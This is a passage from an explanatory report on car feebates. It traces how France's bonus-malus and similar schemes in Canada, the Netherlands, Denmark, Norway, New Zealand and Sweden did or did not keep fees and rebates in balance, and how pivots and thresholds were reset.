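If the pivot was set correctly on the first day and has stayed fixed, the deficit shows how much the average car has improved since the scheme began. The improvement equals the deficit divided by the product of the rate and the number of cars sold. In year five of the first example, this is €480 million ÷ €20 million per g/km = 24 g/km. If the scheme still balanced after five years, the average car would be no cleaner than at the start. A finance ministry would have to cover the €480 million, even though it results from an improvement that an environment ministry would welcome.

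The measurement covers only emissions per kilometre in official tests, and it counts any fall, whatever the cause. Total emissions also depend on how many cars people buy and how far they drive. Cleaner cars are cheaper to drive, so people drive them more. ITF estimates that this extra driving cancels 10 to 20 per cent of the carbon savings from better fuel economy.

By the same equation, halving the rate to €10 would reduce the year-five deficit to roughly €240 million, but it would also halve the reward for choosing or building a cleaner car. Lowering the pivot to 116 g/km would remove the whole deficit without reducing that reward.

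## What happened to the balance in France?

The French bonus-malus took effect in January 2008. The government intended the fees to pay for the rebates, but the scheme lost €214 million in its first year and more than €500 million in each of the next two. It balanced in 2012, after three rounds of tightening, and ran surpluses from 2014 to 2018, when very few buyers still qualified for a rebate. By 2020 the state was paying for the rebates out of its general budget.

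The balances below come from *Bonus-malus automobile* (Kessler, Morvillier and colleagues, 2021), a study for the French climate economics institute I4CE. The study takes its figures from reports by the Cour des comptes, the state auditor, and counts premiums for scrapping old cars as rebates. The other columns draw on parliamentary reports, ministers' answers and finance laws.

| Year | Zero band, or start of fees (g/km) | Average new car (g/km) | Fees | Rebates | Balance |
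|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | no scheme | 149 | | | |
| 2008 | 131–160 | 140 | €225m | €439m | −€214m |
| 2009 | 131–160 | 131 or 133 | | | −€522m |
| 2010 | 126–155 | 131 (first half) | | | −€516m |
| 2011 | 111–150 | 128 (autumn) | | | −€198m |
| 2012 | 106–140 | | | | −€1m |
| 2013 | | | | | −€5m |
| 2014 | | | | | +€143m |
| 2015 | | about 112 | | | +€76m |
| 2016 | | | | | +€30m |
| 2017 | fees from 126 | | | | +€57m |
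| 2018 | | | | | +€46m |
| 2019 | | 112 | about €490m | €1,134m | −€641m |
| 2020 | | 97 or 98 | | | −€679m |
| 2021 | fees from 110 | | | | |
| 2025 | | | over €700m (estimate) | | |
| 2026 | fees from 108 (new test) | | | | |
| 2027 | fees from 103 (new test) | | over €1bn (estimate) | | |

### Why the first forecast was wrong

The original schedule had a zero band from 131 to 160 g/km, with four levels of rebate below it and four levels of fee above. *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation des effets économiques du bonus-malus écologique* (Mariton, 2009), a report for the finance committee of France's National Assembly, gives the share of new cars at each level before and after the scheme began.

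| Emissions (g/km) | Payment | Share in 2007 | Share in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 60 | rebate of €5,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 61–100 | rebate of €1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 101–120 | rebate of €700 | 20.0% | 35.5% |
| 121–130 | rebate of €200 | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| 131–160 | none | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| 161–165 | fee of €200 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 166–200 | fee of €750 | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| 201–250 | fee of €1,600 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
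| over 250 | fee of €2,600 | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The government also announced that nearly every threshold would fall by 5 g/km in 2010 and by another 5 g/km in 2012. Average emissions had been falling by only 1 or 2 g/km a year, so a cut of 2.5 g/km a year must have looked sufficient.

The schedule would have produced a surplus if people had kept buying the same mix of cars as in 2007. With that mix and the 2.05 million cars sold in 2008, fees would have come to about €477 million and rebates to about €330 million. The government's budget for 2008 put both at €483 million. Its fee forecast was close to what the 2007 mix would have produced, but its rebate forecast, €456 million plus €27 million for people who scrapped an old car, allowed for a large shift towards cleaner models. The match in fees may be a coincidence, but the ministry seems to have expected sales of clean cars to rise sharply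 while sales of the dirtiest ones held steady.

The share of cars carrying a fee fell from 24 to 14 per cent, and average new-car emissions fell by 9 g/km in a single year. Fees brought in €225 million, less than half the forecast. Payments came to €439 million, under budget, so the whole deficit in the 2008 accounts came from the shortfall in fees. Mariton calls the calibration of fee revenue particularly deficient.

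The ICCT's *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy* gives a different explanation, that the government paid far more in rebates than it had projected. Both explanations can be true, because the accounts record when money was paid. Going by the 2008 shares, buyers earned about €548 million in rebates that year and owed about €255 million in fees, for a net cost of about €290 million. The paying agency probably settled many of the rebates for late 2008 in the following year.

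The ICCT partly blames the steps. It says carmakers quickly learned to design cars that tested just below a threshold, and at 120 g/km the rebate jumped from €200 to €700. The share of cars between 101 and 120 g/km rose by more than 15 percentage points in a year, while the share between 121 and 130 fell slightly. This fits the ICCT's explanation, but buyers switching to smaller cars would produce the same pattern, and carmakers had little time to redesign anything in the first year. Mariton also mentions the high fuel prices of early 2008 and a recession that pushed buyers towards cheaper, smaller models, though he adds that the shift continued after fuel prices had fallen.

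### Stable thresholds and a larger deficit

The government knew about the problem within six months. *Green car bonus to push French budget into red*, an AFP story from June 2008, cited a newspaper report that the finance ministry now expected the scheme to cost €200 million. In July, the deputy Jean-Pierre Kucheida quoted the same figure from the budget ministry in *Question écrite n° 28287*. In October, a supplementary budget lowered the fee forecast from €483 million to €283 million, which was still too high.

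The government nevertheless kept the thresholds and amounts unchanged for 2009. When the deputy Christian Eckert asked in *Question écrite n° 31809* how it would correct the imbalance, the ecology ministry replied that it wanted clear and stable rules for car buyers and carmakers. The ministry forecast €328 million in fees and €473 million in rebates, a deficit of €145 million. The 2009 budget planned for a deficit of €161 million, with a lower estimate of fees and €5 million for scrapped cars. The ministry added that companies were planning investments based on the scheme, particularly in electric cars.

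Keeping the thresholds stable was expensive because new cars kept getting cleaner. In the first half of 2009, 54 per cent of new cars earned a rebate and 10 per cent carried a fee. The government had introduced a €1,000 premium for people who scrapped a car more than ten years old and bought a new one emitting no more than 160 g/km. The premium came out of a separate recovery budget, but a buyer who chose a clean enough car also collected a rebate from the bonus-malus. Mariton reports a forecast of 390,000 premiums in 2009, including 140,000 for sales that would not otherwise have happened. If all those extra buyers had chosen cars with the €700 rebate, their rebates would have added €98 million to the deficit.

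Official figures for 2009 differ. In May 2010 the ecology ministry told the deputy Maryse Joissains-Masini, in *Question écrite n° 47783*, that the deficit was about €615 million and that new cars averaged 131 g/km at the end of 2009. Nine months later it told the deputy Francis Saint-Léger, in *Question écrite n° 89658*, that the deficit was more than €500 million and the average was 133 g/km. The €522 million that Kessler and colleagues take from the state auditor's reports is consistent with the second answer and is probably the better figure. The ICCT's estimate of an average loss of €300 million a year over the first three years looks too low. It is a rough calculation from registrations, and the auditor's figures average €417 million.

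Whichever figure is right, the deficit was more than three times the budgeted amount. The average had fallen by at least 16 g/km in two years, while the thresholds had not changed.

Mariton concluded that a bonus-malus isn't meant to balance, and that a balanced one would have failed. That is true only if the thresholds stay fixed, and the government could have lowered them as the fleet improved. He also argued that the rebate was no longer necessary because the fee alone was now a strong enough signal. French policy later moved much closer to relying on the fee alone.

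### Three resets in three years

According to Insee, the French statistics office, France revised the schedule in January 2010, 2011 and 2012, each time to restore neutrality. These revisions lowered the thresholds and changed the amounts, because a step schedule has no single pivot to move.

In 2010 the government made the planned cut of 5 g/km and reduced the €700 rebate to €500 and the €200 rebate to €100. These changes barely affected the balance. According to Kessler and colleagues, half of all new cars still qualified for a rebate that year and only 9 per cent carried a fee. With more than five cars receiving a rebate for every one paying a fee, the average fee needed to be over five times the average rebate for fees to cover the rebates.

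For 2011 the government brought forward the tightening planned for 2012, then went further. It abolished the smallest rebate, which lowered the upper limit for rebates from 125 to 110 g/km, and cut the next two from €500 to €400 and from €1,000 to €800. It also removed the special rebates for cars running on gas and tightened the limit for hybrids from 135 to 110 g/km. Only 32 per cent of new cars earned a rebate. The deficit fell to €198 million, although the government had originally budgeted for only about €150 million.

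The prime minister promised in August 2011 that the scheme would balance the following year. The 2012 budget then forecast a deficit of €112 million. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° I* (2011), the government proposed closing the gap with €34 million in extra fees and €78 million in rebate cuts. The amendment raised the three highest fees from €1,100 to €1,300, from €1,600 to €2,300 and from €2,600 to €3,600. The rebate for cars between 61 and 90 g/km fell to €400, half its 2011 level, and the one for cars up to 105 g/km fell to €100. Fees now started at 141 g/km. WardsAuto reported that the industry minister, Eric Besson, told a trade show the changes would "ensure a balanced budget". The scheme came within €1 million of balancing.

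The midpoint of the zero band is a rough substitute for the pivot and helps explain the recovery. In 2009 it was about 145 g/km, some 13 grams above the average new car's emissions. In 2010 the gap was still 9 or 10 grams. By 2011 the gap had narrowed to 2 or 3 grams, because the midpoint had dropped to about 130 g/km while the average had fallen only to 128. By 2012 the government had lowered the midpoint by 22 grams in four years, rather than the 10 grams originally scheduled.

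In their report for the Sénat (the upper house), *Rapport général sur le projet de loi de finances pour 2012*, Bricq, Miquel and colleagues (2011) attribute the repeated corrections to chronic underestimation of how far carmakers and buyers could adapt. They also worry that bringing the timetable forward by a year made the scheme less predictable. By then the government had little choice, since it had lost almost €1.5 billion in four years on a scheme that was supposed to pay for itself. Keeping the 2009 thresholds for the sake of stability had made larger and less predictable changes necessary later.

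On top of the one-off fees, owners of cars first registered in 2009 that emitted more than 250 g/km had to pay €160 every year. The government lowered this threshold too, to 190 g/km for 2012. Cars above 250 g/km were less than 1 per cent of the market in 2008, so the original annual fee could not have reduced the deficit much.

### An account that couldn't run a deficit

The scheme could easily run a deficit because the government had set it up in a type of account that French budget law reserves for loans and advances. Mariton found this odd, since buyers never repay their rebates. A special allocation account, which ties particular revenues to particular spending, would have been the natural choice. But once such an account is more than three months old, its spending can't exceed its revenue. The scheme could not have operated under that rule in 2008 or 2009, when the treasury's cash covered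 the shortfall.

From 2012 the government did use a special allocation account. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II* (2011) set revenue and spending at €234 million each, with €226 million of the spending for rebates and €8 million for scrapping old cars. Bricq and colleagues welcomed the change because any shortfall would now force a visible decision. Parliament could vote extra money or raise the fees, or the government could cut the rebates by decree.

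The state could still subsidise the new account. In August 2012 the government increased the rebates again as part of a plan to help the car industry. The limit for electric cars rose from €5,000 to €7,000, the limit for hybrids doubled to €4,000, and rebates for efficient petrol and diesel cars went up by €100 to €150. Fees rose in January 2013, but the ministry still expected a €50 million deficit and covered it with a payment from the state. The deputy Jean-Luc Warsmann wrote in *Question écrite n° 25950* that the scheme had collected €69 million and paid out €104 million by 10 April. The ministry replied that it was now following registrations closely and considering several ways to restore the balance.

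Kessler and colleagues put the final deficit for 2013 at only €5 million. They define the balance as fees minus aid, which should leave out the €50 million subsidy. If so, the government corrected most of the gap within the year, which it had failed to do in 2008 or 2009.

### Surpluses with very few rebates

The surpluses began in 2014, when the share of new cars earning a rebate fell from 37 to 3 per cent, and the share stayed below 5 per cent until 2019. From 2015 the government paid rebates only for electric and hybrid cars. It ended rebates for non-plug-in hybrids in 2017 and for plug-in hybrids in 2018. The scheme therefore went into surplus when it had largely stopped paying rebates for lower-emission petrol and diesel cars. More than 80 per cent of the cars sold in 2014, 2015 and 2016 were in the zero band.

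The fee schedule stayed the same throughout those three years, and the surplus shrank each year.

| Year | Share of new cars carrying a fee | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17% | €143m |
| 2015 | 14% | €76m |
| 2016 | 12% | €30m |

This pattern is expected when a fleet improves under fixed thresholds. The fall in the share of fee payers is hard to explain without improvements in petrol and diesel cars. Those improvements may not explain the whole pattern, though, since a few thousand more electric cars would also have increased spending noticeably.

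In 2017 the government replaced the fee steps between 126 and 190 g/km with a schedule that changed at every gram. The share of cars subject to a fee almost tripled, to 34 per cent, and the surplus recovered to €57 million. The ICCT praised the new design for rewarding every gram removed within that range and for being easier to keep in balance.

That would have helped a great deal in 2008, when about three-quarters of the cars subject to a rebate or fee received a rebate. By 2017, almost no rebates were left to connect to the line. A petrol car emitting 100 g/km received nothing, and would still have received nothing at 90. France had solved the problem of steps for fees, but it had ended rebates for most of the cars that had once received them.

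Later schedules continued in the same direction. The fee had 4 levels in 2008 and 72 in 2021, and its maximum rose from €2,600 to €30,000. Kessler and colleagues found that in 2019, 71 per cent of new cars carried either no fee or one of no more than €50, and only about 6 per cent carried one above €773. They link the rise in average emissions between 2016 and 2019 to the popularity of SUVs and the decline of diesel.

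### Rescaling the thresholds for a new test

In March 2020 France changed the emissions test used to set the fees. The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), dated from 1973 and lasted 20 minutes. Its replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), lasts 30 minutes, uses more realistic conditions and takes account of a car's equipment. The French carmakers' association estimates that the same car's measured CO2 emissions are about 20 per cent higher on the new test.

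A regulator who ignored the change would loosen or tighten the scheme by accident. At the 2019 average of 112 g/km, a 20 per cent increase is about 22 g/km. In a feebate with a fixed pivot and a rate of €20 per g/km, that increase would bring in an extra €440 per car sold, even though no car had become dirtier. To keep the scheme equally strict, the regulator has to raise the pivot by the same proportion. The French fee started at 110 g/km on the old scale in 2021, or about 132 g/km on the new one.

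No single conversion factor is right for every car. Only the new test accounts for equipment, so two versions of the same model can score the same on the old test but differently on the new one. A conversion that is right on average still helps some buyers and costs others money.

The new scale also narrows the gap between test results and real driving. That gap had inflated the rebates from the beginning. Kessler and colleagues cite France Stratégie, the government's policy institute, which found that new cars' emissions fell by 30 per cent in laboratory tests between 2001 and 2017 but by only 10 per cent on the road. They report that a gap of about 14 per cent remains under the new test. The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, whose actual emissions can reach twelve times the test result, depending on how people use them.

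### How the fees and rebates came apart

The surpluses ended because the government introduced a conversion premium in 2018 for people who replaced an old car. Unlike the rebate, the premium covered petrol and diesel models. In 2019 the premium cost €820 million and the electric-car rebate €314 million. Kessler and colleagues report a €641 million deficit for that year, which implies that the fees raised about €490 million. Without the premium, the fees would have covered the rebates with almost €180 million left over. Over 85 per cent of the premium's spending in late 2019 went on petrol and diesel cars.

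During the pandemic the government raised the maximum rebate to €7,000 and made plug-in hybrids eligible again until mid-2021. It also offered 200,000 enlarged conversion premiums. Spending on rebates almost doubled in 2020, and the deficit reached €679 million. By then the aid was supporting the car industry, much as it had in 2009, and fee revenue no longer limited it.

The government also changed how it budgeted for the aid. According to a Sénat report, in 2020 the aid was part of programme 174, an energy and climate line in the ecology budget that also paid for home renovation. The Sénat records that the government split the aid between the ecology budget and its recovery plan in 2021. Sénat rapporteurs found that rebates pushed spending up strongly in 2023, and in 2024 the Sénat described an overspend large enough to threaten the whole programme.

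The government then cut the 2025 budget for car aid to a quarter of its previous level. It abolished the conversion premium, lowered the electric-car rebates and stopped funding subsidised leasing from the budget. The leasing scheme, which lets households with modest incomes lease an electric car cheaply, is now funded through energy-savings certificates. Under the certificate system, the state obliges energy suppliers to fund efficiency measures, and the suppliers can pass the cost on to their customers. According to the Sénat, the cut went too far, and halfway through the year the government had to improvise a way to take the electric-car rebate off the budget as well.

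Fees on high-emission cars therefore no longer determine how much France can spend on clean ones. French deputies who propose to reduce revenue have to suggest a replacement, and a recent amendment in the Assemblée nationale to soften the fee proposed a surcharge on tobacco. Under the 2012 account, lower fees would have meant lower rebates unless parliament found other money.

### The fees in 2026 and 2027

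The government confirmed in a 2026 answer to the Assemblée nationale that the CO2 fee now applies to new combustion cars from 108 g/km. Its first draft of the 2025 budget had proposed 106, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. The law already sets 103 g/km for 2027. If the new emissions test gives results 20 per cent higher than the old one, the 2026 threshold equals about 90 g/km on the old test, compared with 161 in 2008. On that basis, it has fallen by roughly 4 g/km a year on average, compared with the 2.5 the government originally planned.

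The 2027 schedule in the French government's *Projet de loi de finances pour 2025* starts at €50 and gets steeper as emissions rise. Going from 103 to 104 g/km adds €25, while going from 120 to 121 adds €110. Lowering the threshold by shifting the whole curve 5 g/km to the left would raise money, and it would also put a car at 120 g/km on a steeper part of the curve, so its maker would gain more from each gram it removes. If the schedule were a straight line, the shift would not change that gain.

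France has added a second fee, based on weight. It began in 2022 at €10 for every kilogram above 1,800 kg, and the environment minister expected it to affect 2 or 3 per cent of new cars. A citizens' assembly on climate had asked for a threshold of 1,400 kg. The 2025 finance law lowered the threshold from 1,600 to 1,500 kg from January 2026, according to an amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale to delay the change. One attraction of a weight fee is that carmakers can't lower it by specially preparing a car for a laboratory test.

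Deputies who oppose the increases estimate that the latest changes affect 66 per cent of sales in 2025, 72 per cent in 2026 and 77 per cent in 2027. In another amendment in the Assemblée nationale, they estimate revenue at more than €700 million in 2025 and more than €1 billion in 2027. Opponents have a reason to choose high estimates, but even half the 2027 figure would be more than twice what the fees raised in 2008.

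The government had planned to tighten the CO2 fee again in 2028, but the 2026 finance law dropped that step, according to the leasing company Alphabet's *Fiscalité et réglementation des véhicules d'entreprise en 2026* (2026). If the fee schedule stays fixed after 2027, revenue will probably fall as new cars get cleaner, as it seems to have done between 2014 and 2016. The loss would now fall on the general budget, since there is no longer a rebate fund.

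## Did Canada and other countries keep fees and rebates in balance?

Canada, France and the Netherlands each started a feebate between 2006 and 2008 and wanted the fees to cover the rebates. Bunch and colleagues found that all three paid out more than they collected. Canada ended its rebates after two years and kept the fees. The Netherlands covered the shortfall with another car tax and later replaced the feebate. Denmark and Norway also ran feebates but did not try to balance them, which was much easier.

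### Canada's separate thresholds

The Canadian government announced its Vehicle Efficiency Incentive in the March 2007 budget. Investment Executive reported at the time that it combined rebates for fuel-efficient vehicles, neutral treatment for a broad range of average ones, and a tax on inefficient ones. The government called the rebate ecoAUTO and the tax the Green Levy, and each had its own thresholds.

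| | Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | Approximate CO2 (g/mi) | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate for cars | 6.5 or less | 245 or less | C$1,000 to C$2,000 |
| Rebate for SUVs and minivans | 8.3 or less | 314 or less | C$1,000 to C$2,000 |
| Green Levy | 13 or more | 491 or more | C$1,000 to C$4,000 |

The rebate grew by C$500 for every half litre below the threshold. The levy grew by C$1,000 for every litre above 13, up to a maximum at 16. CTV News reported that neither the rebate nor the levy applied to pick-up trucks.

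The rules that the Government of Canada (2007) published also gave rebates to cars able to run on E85, a fuel containing up to 85 per cent ethanol, if they used no more than 13.0 litres of it per 100 km. The Chrysler Sebring qualified at exactly 13.0, the figure at which the levy began for petrol cars. (A litre of E85 contains less energy than a litre of petrol.)

The zero band was so wide that a car could use almost twice as much fuel as the rebate allowed before it incurred the levy. *Deals on Wheels* (Banerjee 2007), an analysis for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, quotes a newspaper report that finance officials expected about 5 per cent of vehicles on the market to carry the levy and about 3 per cent to earn a rebate, which would leave about 92 per cent with neither. A carmaker that cut a model's fuel use from 12 litres per 100 km to 7 would have gained nothing from the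 scheme.

### What Canada expected and what it got

As planned, the scheme almost balanced. The government set aside C$160 million for two years of rebates, and the Government of Canada's *Promoting Cleaner Transportation* (2007) lists another C$36 million over the same period for taking old cars off the road, for a total of C$196 million. The government expected the levy to raise just over C$100 million a year, or a little over C$200 million in two years. These figures leave out the revenue it gave up by abolishing an older tax on heavy vehicles.

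| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Rebates over two years | C$160m | C$188m |
| Green Levy per year | just over C$100m | C$44.3m in 2007–08 |

Bunch and colleagues report the levy's revenue for only one year. If the levy raised the same amount in the second year, rebates exceeded levy revenue by about C$99 million. The shortfall in levy revenue, at least C$111 million, would then be about four times the C$28 million overspend on rebates. France's first forecast was wrong in the same way.

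Part of the shortfall came from how the scheme started. Rebates applied to every qualifying vehicle sold from 20 March 2007, including 2006 models already in showrooms. The levy applied only to vehicles that reached dealers after 19 March, so dealers could sell their existing stock of inefficient cars without the levy. In its first year, the levy raised less than half of what the government expected. Exempt stock could explain the whole shortfall only if dealers had more than six months' supply of these cars.

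The numbers of buyers suggest a larger problem. By late March 2009 the government had sent out 167,000 rebate cheques, an average of 83,500 a year, worth about C$1,120 each. The smallest levy was C$1,000, so at most 44,300 vehicles could have carried a levy in 2007–08. Finance officials had expected five vehicles with a levy for every three with a rebate. In practice there were nearly two rebates for every levy, and probably more. The officials may have counted models on sale rather than cars sold, which could have made the forecast wrong because it gives a guzzler that few people buy the same weight as a popular small car.

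### The Honda Fit and the two agencies

Honda's small car, the Fit, missed the rebate threshold by 0.1 miles per gallon and received nothing, while its competitor, the Toyota Yaris, earned C$1,000. If rebates had followed a straight line at the scheme's own rate of C$1,000 per litre, a car 0.1 miles per gallon short of the threshold would have been only about C$18 worse off than a car on it. Honda called the standard unfair in a full-page newspaper advertisement and paid Fit buyers its own rebate.

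For the next model year, Honda improved the Fit and the Civic enough to qualify. The scheme was meant to encourage such improvements, but the change to the Fit saved very little fuel and cost the fund at least C$1,000 for every Fit sold. Autoblog's *CD Howe Institute recomends changes to Canada's ecoAuto program* (2007) reports the institute's proposal to make rebates proportional to fuel economy, which would have removed the jump in the rebate at the qualifying threshold.

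Other carmakers objected mainly to the lack of warning. A national advisory body had recommended against feebates unless they formed part of a broader policy, so the government's decision to go ahead surprised the industry. One advantage of the abrupt start was that Canadian buyers had no time to rush to buy high-emission cars before the fees applied. Buyers in Norway and Denmark did this, which raised average emissions between the announcement of the new tax and its start.

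Separate agencies ran the rebates and the levy. Transport Canada chose the eligible vehicles and funded the rebates, while Service Canada posted the cheques. The finance department was responsible for the levy, and the Canada Revenue Agency administered it. Buyers had to apply for a rebate, and the first cheques went out on 1 October 2007, more than six months after the scheme began. The levy applied before the sale, when a vehicle was delivered to the dealer, so a buyer might see it only as a higher price.

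Bunch and colleagues think this division probably made the scheme harder to coordinate. It would certainly have made a correction awkward: the department that could see rebates running over budget had no control over the levy. Even routine decisions came late. The Government of Canada (2007) released the list of eligible 2008 models on 7 December 2007, when people had already been buying 2008 models. (Bunch and colleagues date the decision on the 2008 threshold to December 2008, which seems to be a slip.)

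### Why Canada kept only the levy

The 2008 budget ended the rebate from 31 March 2009 and kept the levy. Finance officials said they had never planned to extend the rebate beyond two years, according to CTV News. The government's October 2007 description of ecoAUTO as a two-year programme supports their account.

Bunch and colleagues suspect there were other reasons for ending the scheme. In their comparison of countries, they write that the failure to balance fees and rebates "undoubtedly played a role". In their detailed account of Canada, they attribute the decision mainly to industry opposition. Both explanations are inferences. They also report that the government intended to revise the rebate thresholds over time, which is slightly at odds with the scheme having always been meant to be so short. CTV News also reported that polls showed the environment slipping as a priority while concern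 about the economy grew.

The tax understandably outlived the subsidy, since it affected few vehicles, few buyers noticed it, and it brought in money. At C$44 million a year, it would take a little over four years to raise the C$188 million that the rebates had cost. Canada could have recovered the whole amount by about the middle of 2011, provided sales of inefficient cars held up.

Ontario's older scheme had the opposite imbalance. Banerjee reports that 90 per cent of cars sold there carried a C$75 tax, while the most efficient earned a C$100 rebate. Even if the other 10 per cent had all earned the rebate, the C$75 taxes alone would have raised almost seven times what the province paid out. These amounts were too small to influence many car buyers, and Banerjee thinks most buyers didn't know about them.

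### The Dutch class pivots

The Netherlands built its feebate on an existing label. From 2001, new cars carried an energy label from A to G. The label compared a car's CO2 emissions with those of other cars of the same footprint and, with less weight, with the average of all new cars. In July 2006 the government attached a fee or rebate to each letter. These are the amounts from February 2008:

| Label | Emissions relative to the benchmark | Payment |
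|---|---|---|
| A | more than 20% below | rebate of €1,400 |
| B | 10–20% below | rebate of €700 |
| C | 0–10% below | none |
| D | 0–10% above | fee of €400 |
| E | 10–20% above | fee of €800 |
| F | 20–30% above | fee of €1,200 |
| G | more than 30% above | fee of €1,600 |

Suppose large cars average 200 g/km and small ones 120, and ignore the part of the label that uses the average of all cars. A large car that emits 170 g/km is 15 per cent below its class average, so its buyer receives €700. A small car that emits 125 g/km is 4 per cent above its class average, so its buyer pays €400 and is €1,100 worse off than the buyer of the large car, even though the small car emits less.

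The government intended to update the label every year as new cars improved. If it had, a general improvement would have left most cars with the same letter and cost the fund nothing. But officials had trouble with the formula and didn't change the label between 2007 and 2010. More and more cars moved into the green classes, A to C.

Such a delay can cost more than expected. If every car's emissions fell by a tenth and the benchmarks did not change, most cars would move up one letter. The fund loses €400 when a car moves from D to C and €700 when it moves from C to B. About 500,000 people bought new cars in the Netherlands in 2008. If 400,000 of those cars had moved up a letter, the fund would have lost at least €160 million a year.

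The actual loss was much smaller, €42 million in the first eighteen months, and most of that period came before the label went out of date, so outdated benchmarks can't be the main reason the scheme began in deficit. From the start, more buyers chose cars with an A or B label, and some of them were probably responding to fuel prices. The share of A and B cars fell after petrol became cheaper in late 2006 and rose again with fuel prices in 2007, although the feebate hadn't changed.

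The government responded by raising the general registration tax, which every buyer of a new car already paid. The correction was small, since the tax brought in €3.4 billion in 2007 and an increase of about 1 per cent would have covered the early losses. Raising the tax resembled resetting the pivot, because lowering the pivot in a straight-line feebate adds the same charge to every car. But the Dutch tax depended on a car's price, so buyers of expensive cars contributed more to closing the gap, whatever their cars emitted.

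In February 2008 the government also increased the fees and rebates to the amounts in the table. That strengthened the incentive but wasn't a reliable way to fix the deficit. If a scheme pays out more than it collects, raising every fee and rebate by the same proportion raises the deficit by that proportion.

The class pivots failed instead because buyers didn't understand them. The Dutch motoring association ANWB surveyed people who had bought a car in 2007 or planned to buy one in 2008. Three-quarters knew the label, but many didn't realise that it depended on a car's size. Three-quarters said they would prefer an absolute scale, while a fifth thought that would mean comparing unlike cars. In a separate survey, importers representing 94 per cent of imported cars considered the comparison within size classes suitable for informing the public, but they too found that buyers were generally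 unaware of it.

From 2010 the government moved to a registration tax based on a car's absolute emissions. The tax would be zero for petrol cars up to about 110 g/km and diesel cars up to 95 g/km, and higher for dirtier cars. Bunch and colleagues observe that the scheme would therefore stop being a feebate.

### Schemes that didn't try to balance

Denmark and Norway had no separate feebate fund to keep in balance. They put their feebates inside much larger car taxes, so a rebate meant a smaller tax bill.

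Denmark's rates would have made it hard to balance fees and rebates. A petrol car earned a rebate of 4,000 kroner for every kilometre per litre above 16 but was charged only 1,000 kroner for every kilometre per litre below it. A car that got 20 kilometres per litre therefore earned 16,000 kroner, which took the fees from four cars at 12 to fund. The Danish treasury could absorb a shortfall because the registration tax raised 24 billion kroner in 2007.

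Norway, by contrast, set its pivot well below average emissions, at 120 g/km when the average new car emitted about 155. The average car therefore carried a charge of roughly $3,000, while a car at 100 g/km earned a discount of about $1,700. Fees from average cars could pay for many discounts, and new cars would have had to become much cleaner before the scheme lost money. Buyers were used to high car taxes, since the full registration tax roughly doubled the price of a new car. A government starting from low car taxes would find it much harder to introduce such a strict pivot.

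### Two later schemes with electric cars

New Zealand's Clean Car Discount began in July 2021 with rebates for electric cars and plug-in hybrids. The government added fees only in April 2022, so public money paid for the first nine months of rebates. After that, fees were supposed to cover the rebates, but the rebates cost more than the fees brought in. In July 2023 the government cut the largest rebates, raised the fees and tightened the thresholds. A new government that had campaigned against the fees abolished the scheme at the end of the year. The reset was in force for only six months, too short a time to tell whether it would have restored the balance.

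Under Sweden's bonus-malus, which began in July 2018, buyers of low-emission cars received a one-off bonus, while owners of new high-emission cars paid a higher annual tax for three years. Collecting the fees over three years can create a deficit even if they eventually equal the bonuses. If the cars sold each year earned 300 million kronor in bonuses and incurred 300 million in extra tax, spread evenly over three years, the government would pay out 300 million for the first year's cars but collect only 100 million a year from them.

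| Year | Bonuses paid | Extra tax collected | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300m | 100m | −200m |
| 2 | 300m | 200m | −100m |
| 3 and later | 300m | 300m | 0 |

The treasury is 300 million kronor short from the end of the second year and recovers the money only after the bonuses stop. If electric sales grow every year, the government keeps paying out more in bonuses than it collects in tax. Sweden tightened its thresholds several times and then ended the bonus for cars ordered after 8 November 2022, shortly after a change of government. It kept the higher tax on high-emission cars.

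### Were the deficits bad luck?

All three governments in Bunch and colleagues' comparison planned to change their original benchmarks, but planning was not enough to keep fees and rebates in balance. Canada planned to revise its rebate thresholds but ended the rebates before doing so. The Netherlands planned annual updates, but its formula caused problems. France scheduled cuts to its benchmarks in advance, but they were too small.

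Bunch and colleagues concluded that fees and rebates would be hard to balance without a clear way to make frequent adjustments. They also worried that these adjustments would leave buyers and carmakers unsure what to expect, and suggested that a government might need to take a longer view, as France had. France's deficits, and the sharp tightening that followed, count against that advice.

The three deficits are weaker evidence than they look, because they may share a cause. All three schemes began within eighteen months of each other and were running when fuel prices peaked in 2008 and a recession followed. High fuel prices and recessions both lead people to buy smaller cars, so a forecast made in 2006 or 2007 would probably have overestimated emissions in any of these countries. The figures don't separate this effect from that of the feebates. A deficit is also not inevitable, since France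 balanced its scheme in 2012.

It is just as hard to tell whether the schemes ended because of their finances. Canada's rebate had a fixed term and angered carmakers, Dutch buyers found the label confusing, and New Zealand and Sweden decided to end their schemes after elections. A deficit may have made each scheme easier to end, but a balanced scheme could have met the same opposition.

| Country | Aim | Pivot design | Balance | Response |
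|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2007–09 | Roughly neutral, including money for scrapping old cars | Two rebate thresholds, one fee threshold, very wide zero band | C$188m in rebates over two years; C$44m in fees in 2007–08 | Ended rebates, kept the levy |
| France, from 2008 | Neutral | One schedule of steps with a zero band | Almost €1.5bn lost in 2008–11; balanced in 2012 | Tightened thresholds and cut rebates |
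| Netherlands, 2006–09 | Neutral | Seven steps around a benchmark based mainly on size | €42m lost in the first eighteen months | Raised the registration tax, then taxed absolute emissions |
| Denmark, from 2007 | Part of a revenue-raising tax | One pivot, with a rebate rate four times the fee rate | No separate fund | Treasury absorbed any loss |
| Norway, full feebate from 2009 | Part of a revenue-raising tax | One pivot, well below the average new car | No separate fund | None needed at the start |
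| New Zealand, 2021–23 | Fees to sustain rebates | Rebate and fee thresholds with a zero band | Rebates ran ahead of fees | Reset in July 2023, then abolished |
| Sweden, from 2018 | Cleaner new cars | Separate thresholds for the bonus and the higher annual tax | Bonuses due before most of the tax | Tightened thresholds, ended the bonus, kept the tax |

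## By what rules can the pivot be reset?

Canada, France and the Netherlands all expected to revise their benchmarks, but none started with a rule that tied the size of a revision to the fund's losses. Such a rule is easy to write, but one that keeps fees close to rebates can also move the pivot a long way from one year to the next.

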